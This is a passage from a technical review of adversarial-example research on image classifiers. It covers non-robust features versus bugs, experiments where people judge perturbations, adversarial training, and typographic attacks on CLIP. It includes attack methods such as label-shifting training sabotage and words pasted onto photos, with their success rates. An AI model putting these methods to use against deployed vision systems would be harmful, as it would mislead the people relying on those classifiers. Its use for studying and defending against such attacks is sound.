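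Nakkiran also noticed that the relabelling result implies a way to sabotage training. Training doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so all the names can be shifted by one place. An attacker who could invisibly alter every training picture, but had to keep the correct labels, could therefore make the network call cats birds and dogs deer 43.7% of the time. Nakkiran's own perturbations would be poor for this purpose, because after the same renaming the network would still label about 76% of real pictures correctly.

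### How clean data can produce a fragile network

Nakkiran built a dataset on which ordinary training produces many bugs, without an attacker having to search for them with eleven networks. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either black (every value near −1) or white (every value near +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value. A tenth of the images have the wrong label. A classifier that adds up all the values and takes the sign withstands any attack that changes each value by less than 0.9.

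Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he instead stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

About 1,000 of the training images have wrong labels, which the network has to memorise. A black square labelled "white" differs from thousands of correctly labelled black squares by at most 0.2 in any pixel value. To fit them all, the network must change its answer very sharply between similar images, and an attacker can exploit this. Removing either the pixel noise or the wrong labels eliminates the vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues accept the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial vulnerability.

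Real datasets have wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020) found several in CIFAR and in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave theoretical and experimental evidence that fitting such labels makes a network vulnerable. Adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. But removing the wrong labels did not make ordinary networks robust, so the effect seen with the squares can explain at most part of the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs.

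The squares also show what Nakkiran meant when he called the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". Suppose one feature is +1 for a white image and −1 for a black one. A second feature gives the same answer when all 3,072 values lie within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and the opposite answer for every other image. The two features agree on every real square. But some of the 3,072 values will almost always be close to the 0.1 limit, so an attacker who can change each value by 0.01 can push one past it and reverse the second feature's answer. The second feature is therefore useful and non-robust by the definition, although it is only brightness plus an arbitrary rule about images that never occur. Nakkiran argues that one can build a feature like the second one from any robust feature in any dataset. If so, every dataset has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about the data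 by applying the definition.

This criticism of the definition seems right, and it goes further than Goh's mixed features, which need a fragile pattern to mix in. Nakkiran doesn't have a better definition. The relabelling experiment is better supported than the definition. If an attacker reversed the artificial feature by pushing one value of a white square out of range, and then labelled the square "black", a new network would learn nothing useful about real squares. The networks trained on attacked photographs did learn something useful, so the standard attacks on those photographs must have used more than tricks of this kind.

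### Where else the accuracy could come from

Even when a network learns from relabelled pictures, some of what it learns may be robust features that leak in when the target labels are random. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can move by 0.1. After random relabelling, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack then moves the feature toward the new label, so it averages +0.1 for "cat" and −0.1 for "dog". A network that learns this small difference will do very well on real pictures, where the feature is +1 or −1.

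Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much of the accuracy comes from leaked robust features. He took ten linear features, whose robustness can be proved exactly, from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on only those features. After training on the random-target pictures, it classified 23.5% of real CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Goh concludes that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% total accuracy.

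The 88 looks like a mistake, because it matches the score that Ilyas and colleagues report for Restricted ImageNet (87.9%), while their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If we subtract that from both CIFAR-10 figures, the leak accounts for 13.5 of the remaining 53.3 points, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger, because a deep network can use robust features that no linear classifier can.

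On the fixed-target pictures, the same ten features gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no leakage in these pictures and thought it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy. The fixed-target result is therefore more reliable.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected more broadly that perturbations aren't needed at all. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on test pictures. He then had it label the training set and kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

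Wallace trained a network on handwritten digits, had it label photographs of clothing (it labelled a dress "8", for example), and trained a second network on the clothing with those labels. The second network then recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits, although it had never seen one. Wallace considers all of these experiments, including those of Ilyas and colleagues, to be cases of distillation, because the wrong labels come from a trained model and so contain information about that model, some of which a new network can recover.

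Engstrom and colleagues mostly agree, but they think this supports their view. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this mistake learns the link between green and frogs, which helps it classify real pictures. If the old network's mistakes came from something unrelated to the real classes, learning from them would not help on a test set.

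One of Wallace's own examples supports the same point, though he didn't intend it to. He scattered 32 points on a plane, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points, got 23 of the 32 original labels right. So distillation through attacks works even when the data contain nothing to learn. But the second network was tested on the same 32 points that the first had memorised. On new points with random labels, neither network could do better than guessing, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks did well on pictures that no network had seen before.

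Nakkiran's images are also a problem for Wallace's explanation taken alone. Their labels match the attacked network's answers as well as the labels in the ordinary PGD set do, yet a new network trained on these images recovers almost none of the attacked network's ability. Wallace is right that the perturbations are not necessary for learning, but his experiments don't show what PGD perturbations contain. In his unaltered pictures, a network can learn from things anyone can see, such as grass.

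### Features that help only one kind of learner

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training pictures so that a classifier links it to a class. Such a pattern can predict the label even though it carries no information about the object. They think a truly useful feature should help many kinds of learner.

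Li and colleagues trained networks on each of two versions of CIFAR-10, one rebuilt with a robust network and one with an ordinary network, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They used supervised learning and three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the pictures alone. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion it learns to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and measured its accuracy on real test pictures.

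Some of these methods do worse than others even on ordinary pictures, so Li and colleagues divide each accuracy by what the same method achieves with the original pictures, and then take the lowest ratio:

$$\text{CRU}(g) = \min_{T} \frac{U(g, D, T)}{U(D, T)}$$

$U(g, D, T)$ is the accuracy of method $T$ when it learns only from the features $g$ in dataset $D$, and $U(D, T)$ is its accuracy when it learns from everything in $D$. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case ratio of $U(g, D, T)$ to $U(D, T)$ was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For contrastive learning, the ratios were 0.791 and 0.433. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ratios for diffusion models were 0.861 and 0.141. The 0.307 ratio overstates how useful the non-robust features are, because guessing among ten classes already gives a ratio above 0.1, and a linear classifier can usually beat guessing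 with the activations of an untrained network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* is a stronger title than these results support. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and Li and colleagues confirm that supervised networks learn well from the non-robust set. A self-supervised network never sees the label while it learns. In the non-robust set, the label is related only to a faint pattern, not to the visible content. Suppose an image shows a cat but carries a faint ship pattern. Contrastive training rewards the network for recognising the same cat after cropping and recolouring, and these changes may well erase the pattern. If they do, the linear classifier has to predict "ship" from activations that describe the cat, and it would fail even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly.

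So the low ratio is consistent with non-robust features that predict the label. But it counts against the idea that any network trained on similar photographs will pick up the same features, which is how the non-robust-features account explains transfer. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) presents their finding as a challenge to a theory developed mainly for supervised learning.

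The separation between methods is incomplete, however. On one CIFAR-10 network with 78.51% accuracy, an attack built from the contrastive training task lowered accuracy only to 70.31%. When Li and colleagues simplified the attack to just push the network's activations away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.20%. An attack aimed directly at the classification loss lowered accuracy to 0.78%.

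Self-supervised networks also have non-robust features. Li and colleagues built a training set by attacking a contrastive network. Another contrastive network trained on this set reached 60.02% accuracy, while a supervised network reached only 18.71%. This is evidence that non-robust features are not just an artefact of training with labels. Photographs seem to contain many fragile, predictive patterns, and each training method seems to use a different selection of them.

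### Measuring how far an attack moves other copies

Nakkiran proved that bugs exist by deliberately building them. To measure how often ordinary attacks produce them, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each attacked network, with the same data and method but different random starting weights. An attack that changes a predictive feature should also change the copies' answers, while an attack that exploits a flaw in one network should not.

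They average the probabilities that the copies give to each class, once for the original picture and once for the attacked one, and measure how far apart the two averages are. They then divide by the typical distance between two real pictures with the labels in question:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output of the copies, $x_{src}$ is the original picture and $x_{adv}$ is the attacked one. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\rho$ is its average over pairs of real pictures, one labeled $y_{src}$ and the other $y_{adv}$. If an attack gets a cat classified as a ship, a score of 1 means that it changes the copies' average output as much as replacing a real cat with a real ship does on average,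 while a score near 0 means that it barely changes their output.

For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the result depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column counts only successful attacks. At 1/255 most attacks failed, so the bug-like ones make up about a fifth of all test pictures. At 3/255 nearly every attack succeeded, and the bug-like ones make up more than a third. At 8/255, the usual budget, there are almost none. Exploiting a flaw in a single network apparently takes a smaller perturbation than flipping a shared feature, and once the budget is large enough to flip a shared feature, PGD follows the gradient toward flipping one.

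The 64.3% may not be an accurate count of pure bugs. A change of 1/255 can't alter any network's output much. If a picture already lies close to the attacked network's decision boundary, a small amount of a shared feature may push it across, while the copies, which classify that picture with more confidence, barely change their probabilities. Such an attack gets a low score even though it uses a feature. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, and with a limit of 0.01 the share at 1/255 falls to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features. Conversely, five networks of the same design might share a flaw unrelated to the data, and an attack on it would get a high score.

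Two further experiments make it more believable that bugs are a separate weakness. In one, Crawford and colleagues took pictures attacked with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random changes used in the network's training: mirror flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD attacks kept the attacker's label and 4.5% went back to the original one. Of the attacks built with Nakkiran's loss, only 3.9% kept the attacker's label and 85.7% went back. A predictive feature should survive a flip or a slight crop, because training taught the network to ignore such changes. (A defender might use the instability to spot attacks.) However, the researchers built these bugs deliberately, and the low-scoring attacks that PGD finds by itself at 1/255 may be more stable.

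When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around attacked pictures, they found bugs in narrow, steep dips, while attacks that moved the copies were in dips about as wide as those around real pictures. In the other experiment, they then trained the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for the small change to the network's weights that raises the loss most and lowers the loss there. At 1/255, this raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it cut the share at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%. But the average change needed to flip the shared features on CIFAR-10 stayed at an overall length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This is hard to explain if there is only one weakness, because the method removed many of the bugs but left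 the features as fragile as before.

Adversarial training helps against both kinds of perturbation, but it doesn't eliminate bugs, the perturbations that carry no useful feature. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 61.6% of images attacked at a perturbation size of 8/255, and 36.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10.

### Why rebuilt pictures give so little protection

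Li and colleagues also criticized the pictures that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt with a robust network. If these contain only robust features, a network trained on them should be robust. They tested this with AutoAttack, a set of attacks harder to withstand than PGD alone. At a perturbation size of 4/255, a supervised network trained on rebuilt pictures got only 12.37% right, and a contrastive one got 0.23%. They concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model rather than the data.

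Crawford and colleagues tested whether adversarial bugs could explain the missing part. In their own repetition at 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt pictures scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. If bugs caused the gap, most of the successful attacks should have left the copies unmoved, but only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10. The attacks were using features that the copies had learned too, so non-robust features must have come back. The researchers also rebuilt the pictures again, using the network that had learned from the first rebuilt set. The results looked like the pictures they had started from, with no visible trace of the class they were supposed to represent, as also happens with an ordinary network.

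Their explanation is that robust features often contain non-robust ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had suggested this earlier, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They gave a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as examples of small details that predict the class and belong to a larger pattern that people recognise. They trained networks on relabelled attacks and tested them on pictures rebuilt with a robust network, where only robust features should help. With fixed targets, the networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance level of 11%.

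Springer and colleagues infer that the non-robust features respond to parts of the visible patterns. Alternatively, the rebuilt test pictures may still have contained separate fragile patterns. Either way, rebuilding a picture with a robust network doesn't separate robust features from non-robust ones, so the poor results of Li and colleagues don't show that robust features are insufficient. One also can't treat the rebuilt set of Ilyas and colleagues as purely robust features, which may be why the network they trained on it was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

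## Whether people can recognise what a perturbation adds

The relabelling experiments tested only networks, so they couldn't show whether people can make sense of non-robust features. Other researchers have tested this with volunteers, and their results look contradictory because the tasks differ so much. Picking a network's answer from a short list is much easier than saying what in the picture led to it.

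### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked online volunteers to guess how a machine had labelled pictures, after telling them that its answers were sometimes surprising. The first experiments used 48 abstract patterns from an evolutionary search for images that AlexNet, an early image classifier, would confidently label "bagel", "pinwheel" and so on. Later ones used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered textures. The experiment with rendered objects recruited 400 people, and each of the others recruited 200.

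In every experiment, more than 80% of the volunteers agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average volunteer agreed with the machine, which gives a less impressive picture:

| Task | Volunteers above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
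|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: the 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

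Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 patterns will agree with AlexNet on one pattern on average, so two matches count as above chance. The method also counted half of the people with exactly one match, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of volunteers guessing at random would have been counted as above chance. Of the 335 volunteers who chose among 48 labels in the experiment, none agreed with AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

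Still, 10% is almost five times chance. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, including one that looks like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance. Other patterns had a visible property that fits several labels. For example, AlexNet labelled a fluorescent orange curve a "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for this pattern, and gave them similar choices for nine others. Average agreement with the machine's labels was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When another 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones, they picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time.

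The volunteers evidently saw the orange curve, which is an easy feature to name. The curve rules out most random labels but not "lighter", so it can't be the only reason AlexNet was more than 99% sure of "volcano" when it had 999 other labels to choose from. Picking the right label from a list therefore shows that a person has noticed something that fits the class, but not necessarily the feature the network used. In fairness to Zhou and Firestone, the rival labels in this test were hand-picked to fit the patterns, which made a low score likely. When the only rival was AlexNet's own second choice ("pretzel" for a pattern it called "bagel"), people still preferred its first choice 61.6% of the time.

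How the images are made matters at least as much. Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like images by gradient steps and asked people which of three images matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall, and no single image beat chance. They also chose 20 images that ten different networks classified confidently and in nearly the same way. People again did well when the alternative labels were random, but fell below chance when the alternatives were hand-picked. Images that fool many networks are apparently not much easier for people to recognise.

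Few of these images are slightly altered photographs, so we can learn little from them about the panda photograph. The digits come closest, but people beat chance by only five percentage points on them, even though the attack had altered up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda photograph, even if given only two labels to choose from. They attribute this to the limits of the eye and the screen, not to a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produces some images people can decipher and others they can't, which the limits of eyesight don't explain.

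Zhou and Firestone also doubt that their volunteers could have named the target classes without some idea of the options. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. The cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier has to give a label either way.

### Brief glimpses and long looks

Elsayed and colleagues used real photographs and computed each attack on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, enough to be visible. To make the task harder, they showed each picture to 38 people for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

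As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength and texture but changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of about 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same classes and number of people.

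People might make more mistakes only because the attack degraded the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session where the choices were "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only degraded the aeroplane, people should have chosen "dog" half the time, but they chose the class the attack targeted significantly more often.

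Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. Volunteers looked at two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph was unrelated to that class. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would therefore give the same answer to both questions and score 50%. With perturbation budgets between 2 and 16, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, on average.

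With a budget of 2, people chose the attack's class on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the attack chose it on 85.3%.

A volunteer would score 52% by sensing something cat-like on 4 trials out of 100 and guessing on the other 96, since half of the guesses would be right (4 + 48 = 52). By the same arithmetic, the network detects the signal on about 71 trials. People may instead lean very slightly toward the target class on every trial, which would give the same average. An effect this small would be useless for predicting what one person will say about one picture. But it was statistically reliable across hundreds of people, so the perturbation must carry some information about its target class that human vision can use, which counts against the view that people are blind to these patterns.

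These results don't show that people can recognise what a perturbation adds. Participants didn't have to say what they saw, and a person can lean towards the right answer without being able to describe why. The attacks were also made using groups of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share. An attack on a single network might contain much less that people can sense, and an adversarial bug should contain nothing that points them to the target class, because it carries no pattern of that class.

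People may have been responding partly to edges. Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 people to choose between attacks made on a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the picture, and attacks made on a self-attention network, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other directly. People reliably chose the self-attention network's attacks as more like the target class. Those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preferences rose with the difference in edge strength. The correlation was only 0.16, so edges explain at best a small part of people's choices.

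### Averaging the perturbations of 270 networks

A perturbation might contain a recognisable shape hidden by noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to remove the noise by averaging. They used 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies on each of 270 networks and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. They showed people the average without the photograph and asked which of the 20 classes it belonged to. Twelve people judged each average. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scorer in each group, accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

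This is by far the highest score in any of these experiments, but the correct answer was the class of the *original* photograph. The attacks had no target class and only pushed the networks away from the right answer, partly by subtracting a faint copy of the object. An attack on a shark, for example, leaves a faint shark shape in the perturbation. People recognised this subtracted copy rather than anything the attack had added.

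The part of the averaged perturbation that lies on the object lowers the networks' accuracy more than the part on the background. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part on the object, the accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. With only the background part, which covers a somewhat larger area, it fell to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

The evidence for attacks with a target class consists of examples. A hen perturbed towards "cock" got a larger and redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" got orange fur and stronger stripes. Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes because, with pairs like car and snake, each network changes the picture differently and the changes cancel out when averaged. They also suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from relabelled pictures. This explanation requires recognisable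 features of the target class, but their test with people covered only the original class.

The researchers also didn't show people perturbations from a single ordinary network. They gave those to another network, VGG-16, which was right 4.5% to 5.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But VGG-16 is a poor stand-in for a person, since it scored only 56.0% on the averaged perturbations, which people identified with 80.7% accuracy. Whether people could make out anything in a single network's perturbation therefore remains untested in this setting.

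### What adversarial training changes

Perturbations made against an adversarially trained network look like objects without any averaging, and at a large enough budget people see those objects too. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained ones. They showed each attacked picture to online volunteers for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal classes.

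The ordinary network's perturbations hardly affected people's answers. At the largest budget, a robust network's perturbations led people to choose something other than the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The effect was nearly the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't come from rushing people.

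That largest budget was 30, measured as the overall length of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for such budgets, a typical value changes by about 0.08, or 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. The usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an overall length of at most about 12. So the changes are not subtle, and it is debatable whether a person who reports a dog is wrong, because the altered picture may contain a fairly good drawing of one. But size alone doesn't explain the result, because people's answers didn't change when Gaziv and colleagues moved a picture the same distance towards a real photograph of the target class.

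Menn and colleagues offer an explanation for why adversarial training would make perturbations legible. It starts with two neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness. A linear classifier with weights 2 and 0 on these pixels gives the same output as one with weights 1 and 1, but the squared weights add up to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Adversarial training roughly amounts to keeping the gradient small, which for a linear classifier means keeping the weights small, so it favours spreading the weight over both pixels. Over a whole picture, weights that could have been scattered dots become filled-in patches with outlines, and the perturbation takes the same form because it follows the weights. Adversarial training also discourages non-robust features, so an attacker has to change something larger, such as an ear or a muzzle.

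Seeing a dog in a robust network's perturbation is not evidence that an ordinary network's perturbation also contains one, because robust training changes which features the network uses. Gaziv and colleagues tested both kinds of network with the same limits on perturbation size, and the ordinary network's perturbations didn't make people more likely to choose the target class at any limit.

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found the same contrast in models of the brain. Each model predicts how strongly a brain region will respond to a picture, using a weighted sum of a network's activations fitted to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. Models built on fourteen ordinary networks predicted the scans about equally well, but tiny perturbations drastically changed their predictions, and a perturbation that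 worked on one had little effect on the others. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks carried over better to other models. Those aimed at a region that responds to faces made the picture look more like a face or less like one, and those aimed at a region that responds to scenes added or erased background.

McNeal and Ratan Murty judged these pictures themselves and haven't yet shown them to volunteers or recorded anyone's brain responses to them. They also increased each perturbation until it affected its own model as much as the others affected theirs. Ordinary models needed so little change that their perturbations are too faint for an observer to learn much from, so the side-by-side pictures exaggerate the contrast.

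### Robust networks still sort pictures differently

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a robust network has not necessarily learned human concepts. Using an image generator, BigGAN, and four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, they searched for generated pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one answering "lion" and the other "race car". They found 1,008 such pictures and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

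On pictures designed to make one classifier disagree with another, the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other volunteers matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them about 50% of the time.

The 50% average is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds, because the experiment's design guaranteed it. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, and people had to pick one of those answers, so every choice agreed with one classifier and disagreed with the other. The experiment could still have revealed a single classifier that people sided with against its rivals. Reznik and colleagues simulated such a classifier and found that it would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and none of the four came close. But four classifiers that each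 made a few rare mistakes would give the same result, because the search looks for those mistakes.

A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with closer agreement with people. The pictures are still unusual, chosen because robust classifiers disagree on them, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

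These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls what a network does close to real photographs, but it does not determine where the network puts the boundary between "lion" and "race car" far from them. A robust network can therefore detect what makes a picture more dog-like and still draw the boundary of "dog" where no person would.

### Fragments of familiar things, or artefacts

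The question is still open for ordinary networks, whose perturbations predict the label and bias people very slightly but look like noise. Springer and colleagues think these perturbations look stranger than they are, because many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. A dog has many such parts, and each predicts "dog" about equally well, so each network learns its own selection. An attack on one network then adds scattered fragments that don't form anything recognisable.

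If so, networks should share the larger patterns more than the fragments. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 pictures they had rebuilt from the activations of other networks. It classified 58.3% correctly when the pictures came from another ordinary network, and 79.9% when they came from a network given a very small amount of adversarial training. Attacks made on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer. The crest that appeared when Menn and colleagues averaged many attacks on a picture of a hen also fits this view.

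The inference that a feature is recognisable because it belongs to something recognisable is weaker. Springer and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that robust features are interpretable, and they did not test any features on people. If a photograph of a dog's nose is cut into squares of four pixels, none of the squares looks like a nose. Knowing where the fragments come from would still help, because people can follow an explanation such as "the network relies on the fine texture of the nose" even if they couldn't pick out the texture by eye. But no one has produced a list of such explanations for a real network's perturbations, and the evidence for the overlap was weak on CIFAR-10.

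The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a pattern can be an artefact, which the method of processing creates out of something real, rather than random noise or a property of the thing in the picture. A lens flare, for example, is predictive because it shows where the sun is and how bright, but the landscape contains no row of glowing discs. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When one approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows exactly where the jump is but gives the wrong height for it. People can use these artefacts safely if they know how they arise, but otherwise they may mistake a flare for an object.

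Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts. They could instead be real features that humans cannot perceive, like the colours some birds see in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. To tell the two cases apart, he suggests tracing which design choices produce which features, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and checking whether changing the feature changes the thing one cares about.

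Attacks transfer between architectures, which suggests that the features aren't specific to one design. But Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, as one would expect if the training method helped create the features. Agreement among similar networks also proves little, since similar networks could produce similar artifacts.

The intervention test is too strict for photographs. It would count the checkerboard that the old phone leaves in the animal shelter's pictures as an artefact because removing it doesn't turn a dog into a cat. But removing the dog's fur doesn't do that either, and no one would call fur an artefact. Buckner allows that this requirement may be too strong for some sciences. He also takes "non-robust" to mean "incomprehensible to humans", but the definition doesn't say that.

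His examples suggest that people can learn to name such features. Lens flares have a name because photographers worked out what causes them. Zhou and Firestone may have seen a small case of such learning when their volunteers got better at matching static to labels over just eight trials. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so the volunteers may have improved partly by ruling out images they had already used.

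## Image attacks built from concepts people can name

In some attacks, anyone can name what the attacker added. In the best-known case, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, and the company's image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. For several such attacks, researchers chose what to add based on what they saw inside the network. These cases are the best evidence from images that an attack can work through a concept.

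### From a written word to a label

CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers. It was trained on pictures and text from the internet to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To classify a photograph, a user supplies candidate labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list best matches the photograph's. Words that appear in a picture often appear in its caption too, which is presumably why CLIP learned to read words in images.

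*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons near the end of the vision side of CLIP. The researchers looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, generated new pictures that activated it, and tested it with images of English words. Many neurons responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responded to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the word "spider". The researchers could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons.

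OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance" neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. To see how this neuron can change a label, we can use an approximation from Goh and colleagues, which ignores where things are in the picture:

$$\mathrm{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top} W x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The logit is the label's score, $x_{\text{img}}$ holds the activations of the vision neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ holds the text side's numbers for the label, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. Multiplying $W$ by $x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron, so the score is a weighted sum of activations, apart from scaling. Suppose a picture of a poodle scores 10 for "poodle" and 2 for "piggy bank", and dollar signs are added without changing how the dog looks. If they raise the finance neuron's activation by 5, and its weight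 for "piggy bank" is 2, the "piggy bank" score rises by 10 to 12 and "piggy bank" becomes the top label.

Goh and colleagues tested such attacks by printing a word eight times, at fixed positions, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier fitted to CLIP's activations labeled the photographs, and it was right on 74.2% of them before the attack.

| Intended wrong label | Text added | Pixels changed | Success | How the researchers found it |
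|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

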